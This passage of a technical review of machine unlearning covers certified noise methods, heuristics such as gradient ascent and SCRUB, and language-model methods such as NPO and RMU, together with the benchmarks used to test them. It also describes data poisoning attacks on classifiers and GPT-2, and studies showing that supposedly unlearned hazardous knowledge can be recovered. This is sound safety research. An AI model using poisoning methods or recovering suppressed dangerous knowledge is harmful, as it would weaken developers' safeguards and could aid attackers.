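| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 45% | 23 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The method saves up to half the computation of full retraining at low accuracy and about a fifth at 50% accuracy, which is also poor for CIFAR-10. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that full retraining may still be the best choice for a company with enough computing power.

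Another experiment used a frozen ResNet-18, already trained on public photographs, with a three-layer network trained on top. Unlearning applied only to those three layers, because the ResNet had not been trained on the private data. On CIFAR-10 this reached 85% accuracy in 9 passes, about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100 it reached 60% in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. A network trained with differential privacy from the start never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100 in 50 passes, even with the much weaker guarantee of ε = 50. As with convex models, the noise that differential privacy needs grows with the size of the forget set.

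It is doubtful that these savings come from knowledge kept from the original model. In one of Koloskova and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, η was 0.01 and λ was 50, so every step halved the weights before adding noise. Thirty such steps shrink the original weights about a billionfold. Accuracy collapsed during these steps, then overtook retraining after about one pass of fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that some of the earlier training survived, but the noise may instead have been a better starting point than the usual random weights. Adding all the noise at once also beat retraining, although that noise swamps the original weights too.

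### The cost of a worst-case guarantee

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, give a general reason for doubt. Koloskova and colleagues' proof works for any two starting points, so it also applies when one of them is random weights. If noisy fine-tuning from the trained model misses the desired accuracy 10% of the time, then at ε = 1 the same procedure from random weights misses it at most about 27% of the time. The procedure could therefore train a network from scratch nearly as reliably and in the same number of steps. This means a method with this kind of guarantee can't be both accurate and much faster than the fastest way of retraining. It can still beat ordinary retraining, as in the table above, but the argument implies that most of that advantage would also be available without the original model.

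The argument applies to any method whose number of steps doesn't depend on the starting point, provided that training to a slightly lower standard of reliability takes about as long. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, by Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), describes a similar problem for convex losses. A proof that assumes only that the old and retrained weights lie somewhere in the same ball can't show any saving over retraining. Convexity let Chien and colleagues prove a much smaller bound on the distance between the weights by following the two training runs step by step. Nobody has a practical bound of that kind for deep networks.

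According to *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026), worst-case unlearning can't fundamentally improve on differential privacy if a company has stored no additional information about its data.

### Adding noise one block at a time

Noisy fine-tuning did much worse on a larger network. When Dolgova and Stich applied it to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They also prove that, for fixed settings, Koloskova and colleagues' analysis requires a minimum amount of noise at every step, regardless of the number of steps, though a different proof might allow less.

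Their own method divides the weights into k blocks of about equal size. It applies noisy fine-tuning to one block at a time while the others stay frozen, then fine-tunes the whole network without noise. Each block gets 1/k of the privacy budget, which increases the noise needed per weight, but its weight vector is also shorter by a factor of about √k, which offsets the increase. The noise per weight is therefore the same as before, but with four blocks the noise vector at any one step is half as long. The frozen blocks keep the network partly working while the active block learns. Every block eventually receives noise because any of them may contain traces of the forget set.

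Dolgova and Stich also replace the worst-case distance 2C0 with Δ, an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained weights. They train ten pairs of networks with the same seeds and data order, replacing the removed examples in one network of each pair, and set Δ near the top of the measured distances. This takes 20 training runs, so it saves computation only if the company can reuse the estimate for many similar requests. If the estimate later proves too low, the company can recalculate ε for the finished model without unlearning again.

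The certificate then depends on the true distance being at most Δ, and ten measurements are weak evidence that it is. Even if all ten are below Δ, they show with 95% confidence only that larger distances occur in fewer than 26% of cases, which is far more than a δ of 0.00001 allows. Summers and Dinneen's experiments give further reason for caution, because the smallest possible change to one starting weight led to a very different network.

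In their tests, Dolgova and Stich used the same estimated distance for ordinary noisy fine-tuning as for the block method, so the comparison shows the effect of the blocks alone. When they removed a random 10% of the data, the block method lost less accuracy during unlearning and recovered more of it afterwards, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Two, four and ten blocks worked about equally well. In a separate test, they removed one class from CIFAR-10. The unlearned network had 83.4% test accuracy after 0.85 minutes, compared with 86.1% after 46 minutes for the retrained one.

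Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, also move away from the worst case by fitting the noise to the influence of the example to be removed. They derive such certificates for deterministic training, but their results for noisy gradient descent cover only ridge regression (linear regression with a squared penalty).

### The largest certified networks

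Koloskova and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, with about 20,000 weights, is the largest network that was trained entirely on the data in question, has a certificate at ε = 1 that doesn't rest on estimated quantities, and offers some saving over ordinary retraining. The ResNet-18 they tested is much larger, but only its last three layers had learned from that data.

The largest network tested with weaker certificates is a full ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. Dolgova and Stich's certificate for it depends on the estimated distance Δ. The certificates from Zhang and colleagues and from Mu and Klabjan depend on constants that the researchers chose or estimated from samples. None of these tests involved a language model.

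## Unlearning deep networks without guarantees

The networks that companies use are far larger than any with a meaningful certificate, so removing data from them without retraining mostly requires heuristic methods. These methods need no bound on the loss's curvature or on the distance to the retrained model. Researchers developed many of them on image classifiers.

### What the methods do to the weights

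Fine-tuning on the retain set continues training the network without the forget set, in the hope that new updates will overwrite what it learned from that data. But the weights may hardly move, as with Cao and Yang's resumed training. One variant retrains only the last few layers from scratch. Another adds a penalty that drives many weights to zero, which *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) describes as a form of pruning.

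Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step, so that the loss on the forget set rises. If L_F is the average loss on the forget set, each step is

θ′ = θ + η ∇L_F(θ)

This is hard to control. When a classifier gives the labelled class a probability p, the loss −log p pushes on that class's score with a strength of 1 − p. For a memorised image with p = 0.99, the push is only 0.01. It grows towards 1 as the network gets worse, and the loss has no upper limit, so ascent starts slowly, speeds up and never stops by itself. Deleting many examples can sharply reduce accuracy, a problem that Wang and colleagues list as unsolved under the name catastrophic unlearning. Many methods therefore combine ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, whose average loss is L_R:

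minimise L_R(θ) − L_F(θ)

Amnesiac unlearning, which Graves and colleagues proposed in 2021, records which examples were in each training batch and how that batch changed the weights. To forget an example, the company subtracts the weight changes made by every batch that contained it. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) points out that this needs a lot of storage and can be a poor substitute for training without those updates, since later updates depended on them. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes in batches of 256, the full record would be about 0.9 terabytes. If the forget set is a random 10% of the images, practically every batch contains some of them, and subtracting all the changes returns the network to its random starting weights.

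Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, add noise to the weights, with more of it where it does less harm. Suppose that in some direction the retain set's loss has curvature b and the weights are still a distance r from the retrained ones. Noise with standard deviation s raises the loss by about bs²/2, while the information left about the forget set is at most of order r²/(2s²). If λ is the importance of forgetting relative to accuracy, the best choice minimises

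bs²/2 + λr²/(2s²)

which gives s = (λr²/b)^(1/4). A direction that is 10,000 times flatter gets ten times as much noise. Golatkar and colleagues estimate the curvature by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's outputs react to a small change in the weights.

Their bound on the remaining information assumes that removing a few examples barely changes the trained weights, which nobody can guarantee for deep networks. According to Kurmanji and colleagues, the computation also grows with the square of the number of training examples.

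Some recent evidence supports using Fisher information to find memorised data. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) describes a small image network trained on CIFAR-10 and 500 images of random noise with random labels. Keeping only the 45 or so directions with the highest Fisher information in the first layer preserved accuracy on real images but left accuracy on the memorised noise at only about 30%.

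SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, trains a copy of the original network to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set. Let d(x; w) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' predicted probabilities for input x. It is zero when they agree and grows as they differ. SCRUB minimises

(α/N_r) Σ_retain d(x; w) + (γ/N_r) Σ_retain ℓ(x, y; w) − (1/N_f) Σ_forget d(x; w)

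Here N_r and N_f are the sizes of the two sets, ℓ is the ordinary loss, and α and γ are adjustable constants. Minimising all three terms at once made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates between passes over the forget set and the retain set, then ends with several passes over the retain set.

SCRUB tends to make the error on the forget set as high as possible, which suits the removal of a harmful bias but goes too far for privacy requests. For privacy requests, Kurmanji and colleagues save a copy of the network after every pass. They then measure the final network's error on similar images it never trained on, and go back to the copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that error.

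Other methods change only the weights that seem most relevant to the forget set. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), published by Foster and colleagues in 2024, shrinks weights whose Fisher information is much higher on the forget set than on the training data as a whole. SalUn, published by Fan and colleagues the same year, uses the gradients of the forget set's loss to choose weights, then trains only those weights on the forget set with random labels. Training on random labels can make a network perform worse on the forget set than a network retrained without that data.

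### Speed and remaining accuracy

Apart from Amnesiac unlearning, these methods need no special preparation during training. They can be very fast. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with about a tenth of the training images, chosen at random, as the forget set.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on test set |
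|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 98.3% | 80.8% |
| Retraining | 230 | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 17 | 97.0% | 81.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 96.3% | 79.5% |
| SCRUB | 12 | 89.5% | 78.2% |
| SalUn | 87 | 92.3% | 80.5% |

Gradient ascent took one second, but the network still recognised 96.3% of the forgotten images, against 81.2% for the retrained network. SCRUB came closest of the four methods to the retrained network, but closed only about half the gap. Li and colleagues ran these methods as baselines for their own, so the baselines might have done better with other settings. Their own method reached 82.3% on the forget set in seven seconds.

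The savings are also less certain on other networks. For an image transformer on CIFAR-100, SCRUB took 740 seconds, while retraining took 421. Retraining was relatively quick because it started from a network already trained on other images.

### When the forget set resembles the retain set

Gradient ascent works cleanly only if a network can get worse on the forget set without getting worse on anything else. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is often impossible because the forget set and the retain set have too much in common.

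They begin with a forget set chosen at random. A retrained network has never seen it, so it serves as a second test set, and accuracy on the two can differ only by chance. If the forget set contains n images,

Pr[|test accuracy − forget accuracy| ≥ ε] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 5,000 images, the probability of a gap of three percentage points or more is at most about 1 in 4,000. If a network has memorised the forget set, like the one in the table, its accuracy on that set should fall, in this case from 98% to 81%. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that lowering accuracy on a random forget set inevitably harms the network. But accuracy should not fall below 81%, and nothing in the ascent objective stops it there. SCRUB's return to an earlier copy gives a stopping point for the set as a whole, though the network unlearns individual images at different rates.

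Their simplest theorem shows that ascent can go in the wrong direction from the first step. It concerns logistic regression, with an exponential loss that makes the solution easier to write down. Suppose a weight w responds to a pattern that always indicates the correct label, so that each example with the pattern contributes a loss of e^(−w). With a penalty of λw²/2, the best weight satisfies

w · e^w = s/λ

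In the original training, s is the share of all examples that have the pattern. In retraining, s is the share of retain-set examples that have it. In combined descent and ascent, s is the retain-set share minus the forget-set share.

Suppose 450 of 900 retained examples have the pattern and 25 of 100 forgotten ones do, with λ = 0.01. The pattern's share of the original data is 0.475, which gives a weight of 2.82. Retraining raises the share to 0.5 and the weight to 2.86. Descent and ascent together use 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which lowers the weight to 2.36. Every step in that direction takes the model further from the retrained one, so even stopping early is worse than leaving the model alone. The same happens whenever the pattern is no more common in the forget set than in the retain set. If it is equally common in both, retraining changes nothing, but descent and ascent cancel out and the weight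 goes to zero.

According to the formula, ascent does better when only the forget set has the pattern. Retraining would then give a weight of zero, and ascent moves the weight towards zero. But s is negative, so the weight passes zero and keeps falling unless the pattern is very rare or the penalty is strong. Ascent can therefore remove a pattern found only in the forget set if someone stops it in time, while damaging whatever the two sets share.

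Fine-tuning afterwards may not repair the damage. In another example, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues train a two-weight network on 14 points along a line: five negative points at −1, four positive at 1, one negative at 3 and four positive at 4. The best solution misclassifies only the point at 3. If two of the points at 4 are removed, a retrained network still misclassifies only that point and gets 11 of 12 right. Under descent and ascent, the two forgotten points cancel the two that remain at 4. The network then classifies the point at 3 correctly but the remaining two at 4 wrongly, and gets 10 of 12 right. This solution is a local minimum, which further training on the retain set may not escape.

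The experiments used ResNet-9 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned networks with those of 100 retrained ones. Most runs of gradient ascent, with or without descent, either left the network close to the original or broke it. When the forget set consisted of highly influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. For one other forget set, with 0.2% of the data, some runs that combined descent and ascent brought the predictions closer to those of retrained networks without breaking the network, but these runs took about a quarter of the computation of retraining.

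Some runs of plain gradient ascent looked successful when the forget set was only ten random images. These runs needed the right learning rate and stopping time, which a company could hardly choose without retrained networks for comparison. The main experiments did not include SCRUB, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues expect it to have similar problems because it also pushes the network away from its old answers on the forget set.

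### Removing poisoned data

Poisoned training data makes unlearning failures easier to see, because it has an effect that a network retrained without it should lack. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight heuristic methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, a small language model. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the original training computation, a limit inspired by the 2023 unlearning competition.

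One attack, which placed 750 poisoned images among 50,000, lowered the image classifier's overall test accuracy to 81.7%, compared with 89.2% after retraining without them. Fine-tuning on the retain set raised accuracy to 87.7%. Gradient ascent reduced it to 10%, which is no better than guessing, and retraining only the last layers gave 49.9%. SCRUB was partly successful. It raised accuracy to 85.5%, recovering half of the loss, and recovered about three quarters with 1,250 poisoned images, although Pawelczyk and colleagues write that it completely failed against this attack.

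A second attack made the network misclassify particular images the attacker had chosen. A third added faint random noise to 1.5% of the training images without changing their labels. This noise does almost no harm, but the gradients of a network trained on it correlate with it, and perfect unlearning should remove that correlation. Fine-tuning typically failed against both attacks, though the network's general accuracy stayed high. Gradient ascent reduced the effects of both on the image classifier but not on GPT-2, and no method removed every kind of poison.

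Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why unlearning can fail to remove the effects of poisoned examples. These examples may move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so that a tenth of the training computation is not enough to bring the weights back. Poisoned examples may also move the weights in directions that clean examples don't affect. In linear regression, each example's gradient is a multiple of its input. If all clean inputs lie along (1, 0) and a poisoned one lies along (0, 1), the poisoned example changes the second weight, and training on the clean ones cannot change it back. Tests on linear and logistic regression supported both explanations. The second would also explain why gradient ascent, which uses the poisoned examples' own gradients, sometimes worked where fine-tuning did not.

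Later work has mostly accepted the result. *Position* (2026), a paper about the use of the word "unlearning" for language models, considers poisoning a particularly informative test because the attacker aims to change the model's behaviour, not to make it memorise text. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that slightly altered copies of forgotten images can still distinguish an unlearned network from a retrained one, even when those images were not poisoned.

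Part of the variation comes from how much the corrupted examples have in common, which is how *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) sorts corrupted data. If an attacker puts the same small mark on many images and gives them all the same label, a few weights may be largely responsible for the association. Methods that shrink selected weights can then work well. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) developed one such method from SSD, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But Potion fails badly on randomly mislabelled images, which have nothing in common and probably leave their traces in many different weights. Gradient ascent also does worse on these images.

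Success also depends on whether the company has found all the bad examples. If some remain in the retain set, both fine-tuning and full retraining teach the network the attacker's mark again. Schoepf and colleagues' method adds new neurons to the network, steers the corrupted data into them and then switches them off. In their tests on two image sets, it was the only method that did well across all the types of corruption, including when they had identified only 10% of the bad examples.

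### Different solutions from retraining

An unlearned model can score about as well as a retrained one and still work differently inside. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, tested for this by blending the weights of the two models:

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_retrained + t · θ_unlearned

Cheng and Amiri evaluated blends of the two models at 16 values of t between 0 and 1. Earlier research had found that two networks tend to rely on similar features if performance stays steady along the straight line between them. For most unlearning methods, measures of forgetting did not change smoothly along the line, even when the two models were about equally useful on other data. Cheng and Amiri conclude that these methods generally reach their results by a different mechanism from retraining. The one exception was a method for language models.

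Their most detailed results come from language models, although they also tested CIFAR-10. For image networks trained from random weights, a break along the line is weaker evidence, because two retrained networks can also end up in different loss valleys. Comparing pairs of retrained networks would show how much of the effect comes from unlearning.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) includes a retrained control in its study of class unlearning, where the forget set is every training image of one class. A network retrained without that class never predicts it, so zero accuracy on the class is the correct result. But a network can also reach zero if only its final layer changes, while the earlier layers still group the images of that class together. Golatkar and colleagues raised this concern in 2019, with the example of a digit classifier that stops outputting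 9.

Dehghani and colleagues tested ten methods on three image sets by measuring how well a ResNet-18 could recognise the forgotten class again after they adjusted only its final layer, without using any real images. On CIFAR-10, the control retrained without that class reached an average accuracy of 33% on it, because features learned from the other nine classes also help to separate the tenth. Networks from seven of the ten methods did clearly better than the control. SalUn's networks reached 81%, and those from Bad Teacher, which trains the network to imitate a randomly initialised one on the forget set, reached 96%.

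SCRUB matched the control on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, where its networks recovered to 75% and the control to 47%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, eight of the ten methods left no more than the control did on average.

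## Unlearning in language models

Most unlearning work on language models has been closer to removing a whole class from a classifier than to removing the influence of particular photographs. The earliest experiments, though, used gradient ascent to stop a model from repeating particular passages. From about 2023, researchers chose broader targets, such as a series of novels, all of a model's information about a person, or information that could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon.

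Knowledge of a subject such as a virus has no clearly defined forget set, because it may be spread across textbooks, news reports and forum posts in the training data. Many researchers also work on models whose training data they have never seen. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the forget sets in such experiments may not have been in the training data. The examples only indicate what the model should lose. Researchers usually have no retrained model to compare the result with either, because retraining a large language model for one experiment would cost too much.

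### The Harry Potter experiment

In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tried to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. They trained it on ordinary continuations, whereas gradient ascent would have pushed it away from the books' text without giving it anything to write instead.

To find these, they trained a second copy of the model further on the books. Wherever this copy gave a word a higher score than the original model did, the word probably depended on knowing the books. They then computed new scores:

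new score = original score − α · max(0, second copy's score − original score)

Suppose the text so far is "Harry waved to his friend", and the original model scores "Ron" at 5 and "John" at 3, while the second copy scores them at 8 and 3. With α = 1, "Ron" drops to 2 and "John" stays at 3, so "John" becomes the word the model is trained to predict. Eldan and Russinovich also replaced the books' names and invented words with generic ones. They then fine-tuned the original model on the books, with these substitutes as the words to predict.

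The fine-tuning took about one hour on one graphics processor, compared with more than 184,000 processor-hours for the original training. The model's scores on common benchmarks hardly changed, and its answers no longer seemed to show knowledge of the characters. Other researchers soon found that it could still answer some questions about the books.

### Negative preference optimisation

Most later methods went back to lowering the probability of unwanted text, but tried to avoid the collapse that gradient ascent causes. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and others published in 2024, adapts a technique for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO uses only the worse answers, which are those in the forget set. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to such an answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. For each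 answer, the loss is

L = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a small positive constant. The gradient is that of plain gradient ascent, multiplied by a factor:

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r = 1, so the factor is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 0.18 once the answer has become ten billion times less likely, and about 0.02 after another drop of the same proportion. The loss can't fall below zero, so training slows by itself. As with gradient ascent, developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set.

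The variant SimNPO does not need a copy of the original model. Another, AltPO, also rewards the model for plausible alternative answers, which makes it less likely to produce gibberish.

All of these methods act on particular wordings. Suppose a model answers a question with one phrase 60% of the time, a paraphrase of it 30% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time. If training removes the first phrase and the other answers keep their proportions, the model gives the paraphrase 75% of the time. A 2025 study discussed by Triantafillou and colleagues found this kind of shift with both gradient ascent and NPO. The models no longer produced the target text but produced related text containing the same unwanted knowledge.

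### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), also from 2024, changes what happens inside the model. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and every layer updates them. RMU picks one layer and trains it, with a few layers around it, to produce useless activations when the text is about the unwanted subject. Let h(t) be the activations that the layer now produces for token t, and h₀(t) the ones it produced originally. The loss is

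average over forget text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · average over retain text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here u is a random direction, chosen once, and c is a constant that sets how far to move the activations in that direction. The first term moves the activations for every token of a text on, for example, virology to the same meaningless point, which leaves the later layers with little information about the text. The second term keeps the activations for other text as they were. The method needs example texts on the subject, but they don't have to come from the model's training data.

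RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, from 63.7% to 31.2% on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, where guessing gives 25%. Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a 2024 analysis, reports that RMU works mostly by adding "junk" to the model's internal activations when the unlearned subject comes up, which makes its output incoherent. By contrast, a model that had never read about a subject such as virology would still write coherent sentences about it, though perhaps wrong ones. Removing the junk restored much of the original knowledge, but not all of it.

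### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different problems. The first is undoing the effect of training on certain examples, which they call untraining. The second is removing everything that those examples represent. They want to keep the word "unlearning" for this second problem, which other researchers often call concept unlearning.

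Let A be the training algorithm, D the training data and S the forget set. Let S_full be all the examples in D that show the unwanted behaviour or concept, of which S is a part or the whole. The two problems have different targets:

untraining: a model indistinguishable from A(D without S)

concept unlearning: a model indistinguishable from A(D without S_full)

The first is the standard definition. If the forget set contains every relevant example, the two targets are the same.

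Their illustration uses a data set of shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because it can learn from the remaining circles, but it gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. After perfect concept unlearning of "being a circle or a star", it gets all circles and stars wrong, including those outside the forget set. The illustration assumes that a model trained without any circles or stars would fail on all of them.

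The distinction between untraining an example and unlearning a concept affects which methods and tests make sense. A model trained with differential privacy needs no change to untrain a single example, but could need a large change to remove the concept that the example represents. A membership inference attack is a reasonable test of untraining, but a model could pass it and still retain knowledge of the whole subject from other documents. If NPO stops a model from producing a given sentence but not its paraphrases, it may have failed only at concept unlearning.

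Triantafillou and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". They reply that nobody has defined these terms, and that it is unclear whether they refer to a method's input or its outcome. Given a list of examples, a method may change nothing, remove only the influence of those examples, or remove an entire concept. The second objection is that each paper could simply state which problem it addresses. They admit that getting a large field to agree on definitions is a big undertaking, but think that agreement would make results easier to compare and show which questions are still open, such as how much of S_full a method needs to see.

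Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that their new definition has its own difficulty, since a few examples don't determine a concept. Ten phishing emails could stand for phishing, fraud in general or emails about bank accounts, and each reading has a different S_full. Even if the concept were clear, nobody could list all of S_full in practice. The definition excludes very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because there may be no natural set of examples to leave out.

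Even their own classification of the Harry Potter experiment is open to question. They list it under untraining, as an attempt to remove copyrighted sentences, but Eldan and Russinovich also tested whether the model still knew who the characters were. A model trained without the seven books would know that from reviews, encyclopedias and fan fiction, so by the untraining standard their model was supposed to keep this knowledge.

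A. Feder Cooper and others discussed what the limits of unlearning mean for policy in a position paper posted in late 2024 and published in 2025. Removing examples from a model doesn't guarantee that it will stop producing similar output, because it generalises from what is left, and blocking the output doesn't remove anything from the model. Rules about what a model contains therefore need different technical measures from rules about what it may produce, and unlearning may not fully satisfy either. On safety, Fazl Barez and others argued in 2025 that a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge for a harmful purpose, so removing the danger could also mean removing a lot of useful chemistry or computer science.

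### Benchmarks for language models

Three benchmarks from 2024 shaped much of the later work. TOFU is the closest to untraining. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 answers and then use an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning. Researchers can easily repeat the fine-tuning without the removed authors and compare the retrained model with the unlearned one.

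Its main score, forget quality, is easy to misread. For every question about a forgotten author, the program computes how likely the model finds some wrong answers relative to the right one. It does this for the unlearned and the retrained model and compares the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test uses the largest gap g between the two distributions. For any cut-off, it compares the share of questions below it in each set, and g is the biggest difference. Forget quality is the test's p-value. With n questions, and unless the value is close to 1, it is roughly

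p ≈ 2e^(−n·g²)

Forget quality is a p-value, so a score of 0.99 means only that the test didn't detect a difference, not that 99% of the information is gone. A small test can miss a large difference. With 40 questions, a gap of 30 percentage points gives p = 0.055, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 400 questions, the same gap gives a p-value of practically zero.

WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Unlearning succeeds if accuracy falls towards 25% while general knowledge remains. This task is closer to concept unlearning, but there is no model trained without the subject to show what accuracy to expect. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) notes that most papers report WMDP accuracy beside the overall MMLU score, which can hide damage to neighbouring subjects. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and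 if they counted equally, a drop of 40 points in virology alone would lower the average by only 0.7 points.

MUSE tests unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter books, using six criteria. The model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about its content, or reveal that the text was in its training data. It should stay useful, and the method should handle large forget sets and repeated requests. Triantafillou and colleagues doubt that every method should have to meet all six criteria. A model retrained without a news story might still answer a question about it if other newspapers covered the same story, so untraining doesn't require meeting the second criterion.

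### Recovering the forgotten authors

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, shows that TOFU's scores can be a poor guide to what a model will still reveal. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights on all 200 TOFU authors and applied six unlearning methods to it. Four of them, NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU, change the model's weights. The other two leave the weights alone and add either examples with wrong answers or a short sequence of trained numbers to the input.

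They then tested the four fine-tuning methods further with the 40 questions about two forgotten authors. They put each question to each model in eight altered forms, which gave 1,280 answers. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it contained, and a score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
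| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

By this measure, the best method prevented only about 17% of recoveries. SimNPO had almost perfect forget quality but did no better than NPO.

The recovery rates probably overstate what the models remember. The threshold of 0.2 is low, and when a person checked ten of the answers, the automatic score was correct for only seven. Two of the other three were plausible but wrong answers scored as recoveries. Gupta and colleagues also compared the unlearned models with the original one, but a model that had never learned about the authors would get some answers right too. Their main example of a recovery is the model's correct answer that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author, was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. Putting the same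 eight forms of the questions to a model fine-tuned without the two authors would show how many of the recoveries were guesses.

When the questions were translated into seven other languages but otherwise unchanged, only 2.95% of the answers counted as leaks. But this test measured leaks by the words an answer shared with the reference answer. A correct answer in Arabic or Japanese would share almost none with an English reference, so the rates of zero for those languages mean little unless the models replied in English.

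Gupta and colleagues also conclude that the two methods that don't change the weights get worse as the forget set grows. For one of them, which uses trained numbers, forget quality fell from 0.266 with 40 questions to about 0.001 with 400. But by the formula above, these scores correspond to gaps of about 22 and 14 percentage points, so the model had come closer to the retrained one. The score fell because a test with more questions detects smaller differences.

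*ShadowBench* (2026) supports the main finding with different measurements. During the first pass of training a model to forget Elon Musk, the overlap between its answers and the original ones collapsed, but the model could still identify him as the subject of a question. It lost that ability only when its output as a whole was breaking down.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined the internals of publicly available models that had been through unlearning on cybersecurity. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some of the models chose the right letter on WMDP's questions hardly more often than chance. The report adds that when the researchers compared the probabilities each model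 gave to the full text of the four answers, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had known before unlearning.

The report describes two ways unlearning hid the models' knowledge. In one group, which included the models that looked most successful on the ordinary test, text about cybersecurity disrupted the model's calculations, much as the earlier analysis of RMU had found. In models trained with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers before another answer displaced it just before the output.

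*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, by a researcher who helped develop a method that combines unlearning with retraining, offers an explanation of why abilities are hard to remove. During training, a network compresses its training text into whatever form helps it predict text, so an ability ends up spread across many weights that also do other things. Most unlearning methods barely change those weights. Removing the ability would require rebuilding much of the network, and there is no reason to expect that to take little computation.

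### Filtering the data before training

A developer who removes every document on a subject before training gets exactly the model that concept unlearning tries to imitate, A(D without S_full). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading AI companies do some basic filtering of training data for safety. Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models of biological sequences. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes.

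Filtering the training data withstands later fine-tuning on the missing subject much better than unlearning does. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and others trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text without material about biological threats. These models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such material. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarizes this study and another as showing that undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing measures applied after training.

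Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. To measure a model's knowledge of a subject, they found the point in an ordinary model's training at which it predicted text on that subject equally well. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts such text as well as the ordinary one did after 60% of its training. Even a perfectly filtered model scores well above zero, because general knowledge of language helps it predict any text.

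Fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens from the subjects it was supposed to lack mostly reversed the effect of the unlearning method tested, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set. Models trained on filtered data recovered much less of the knowledge.

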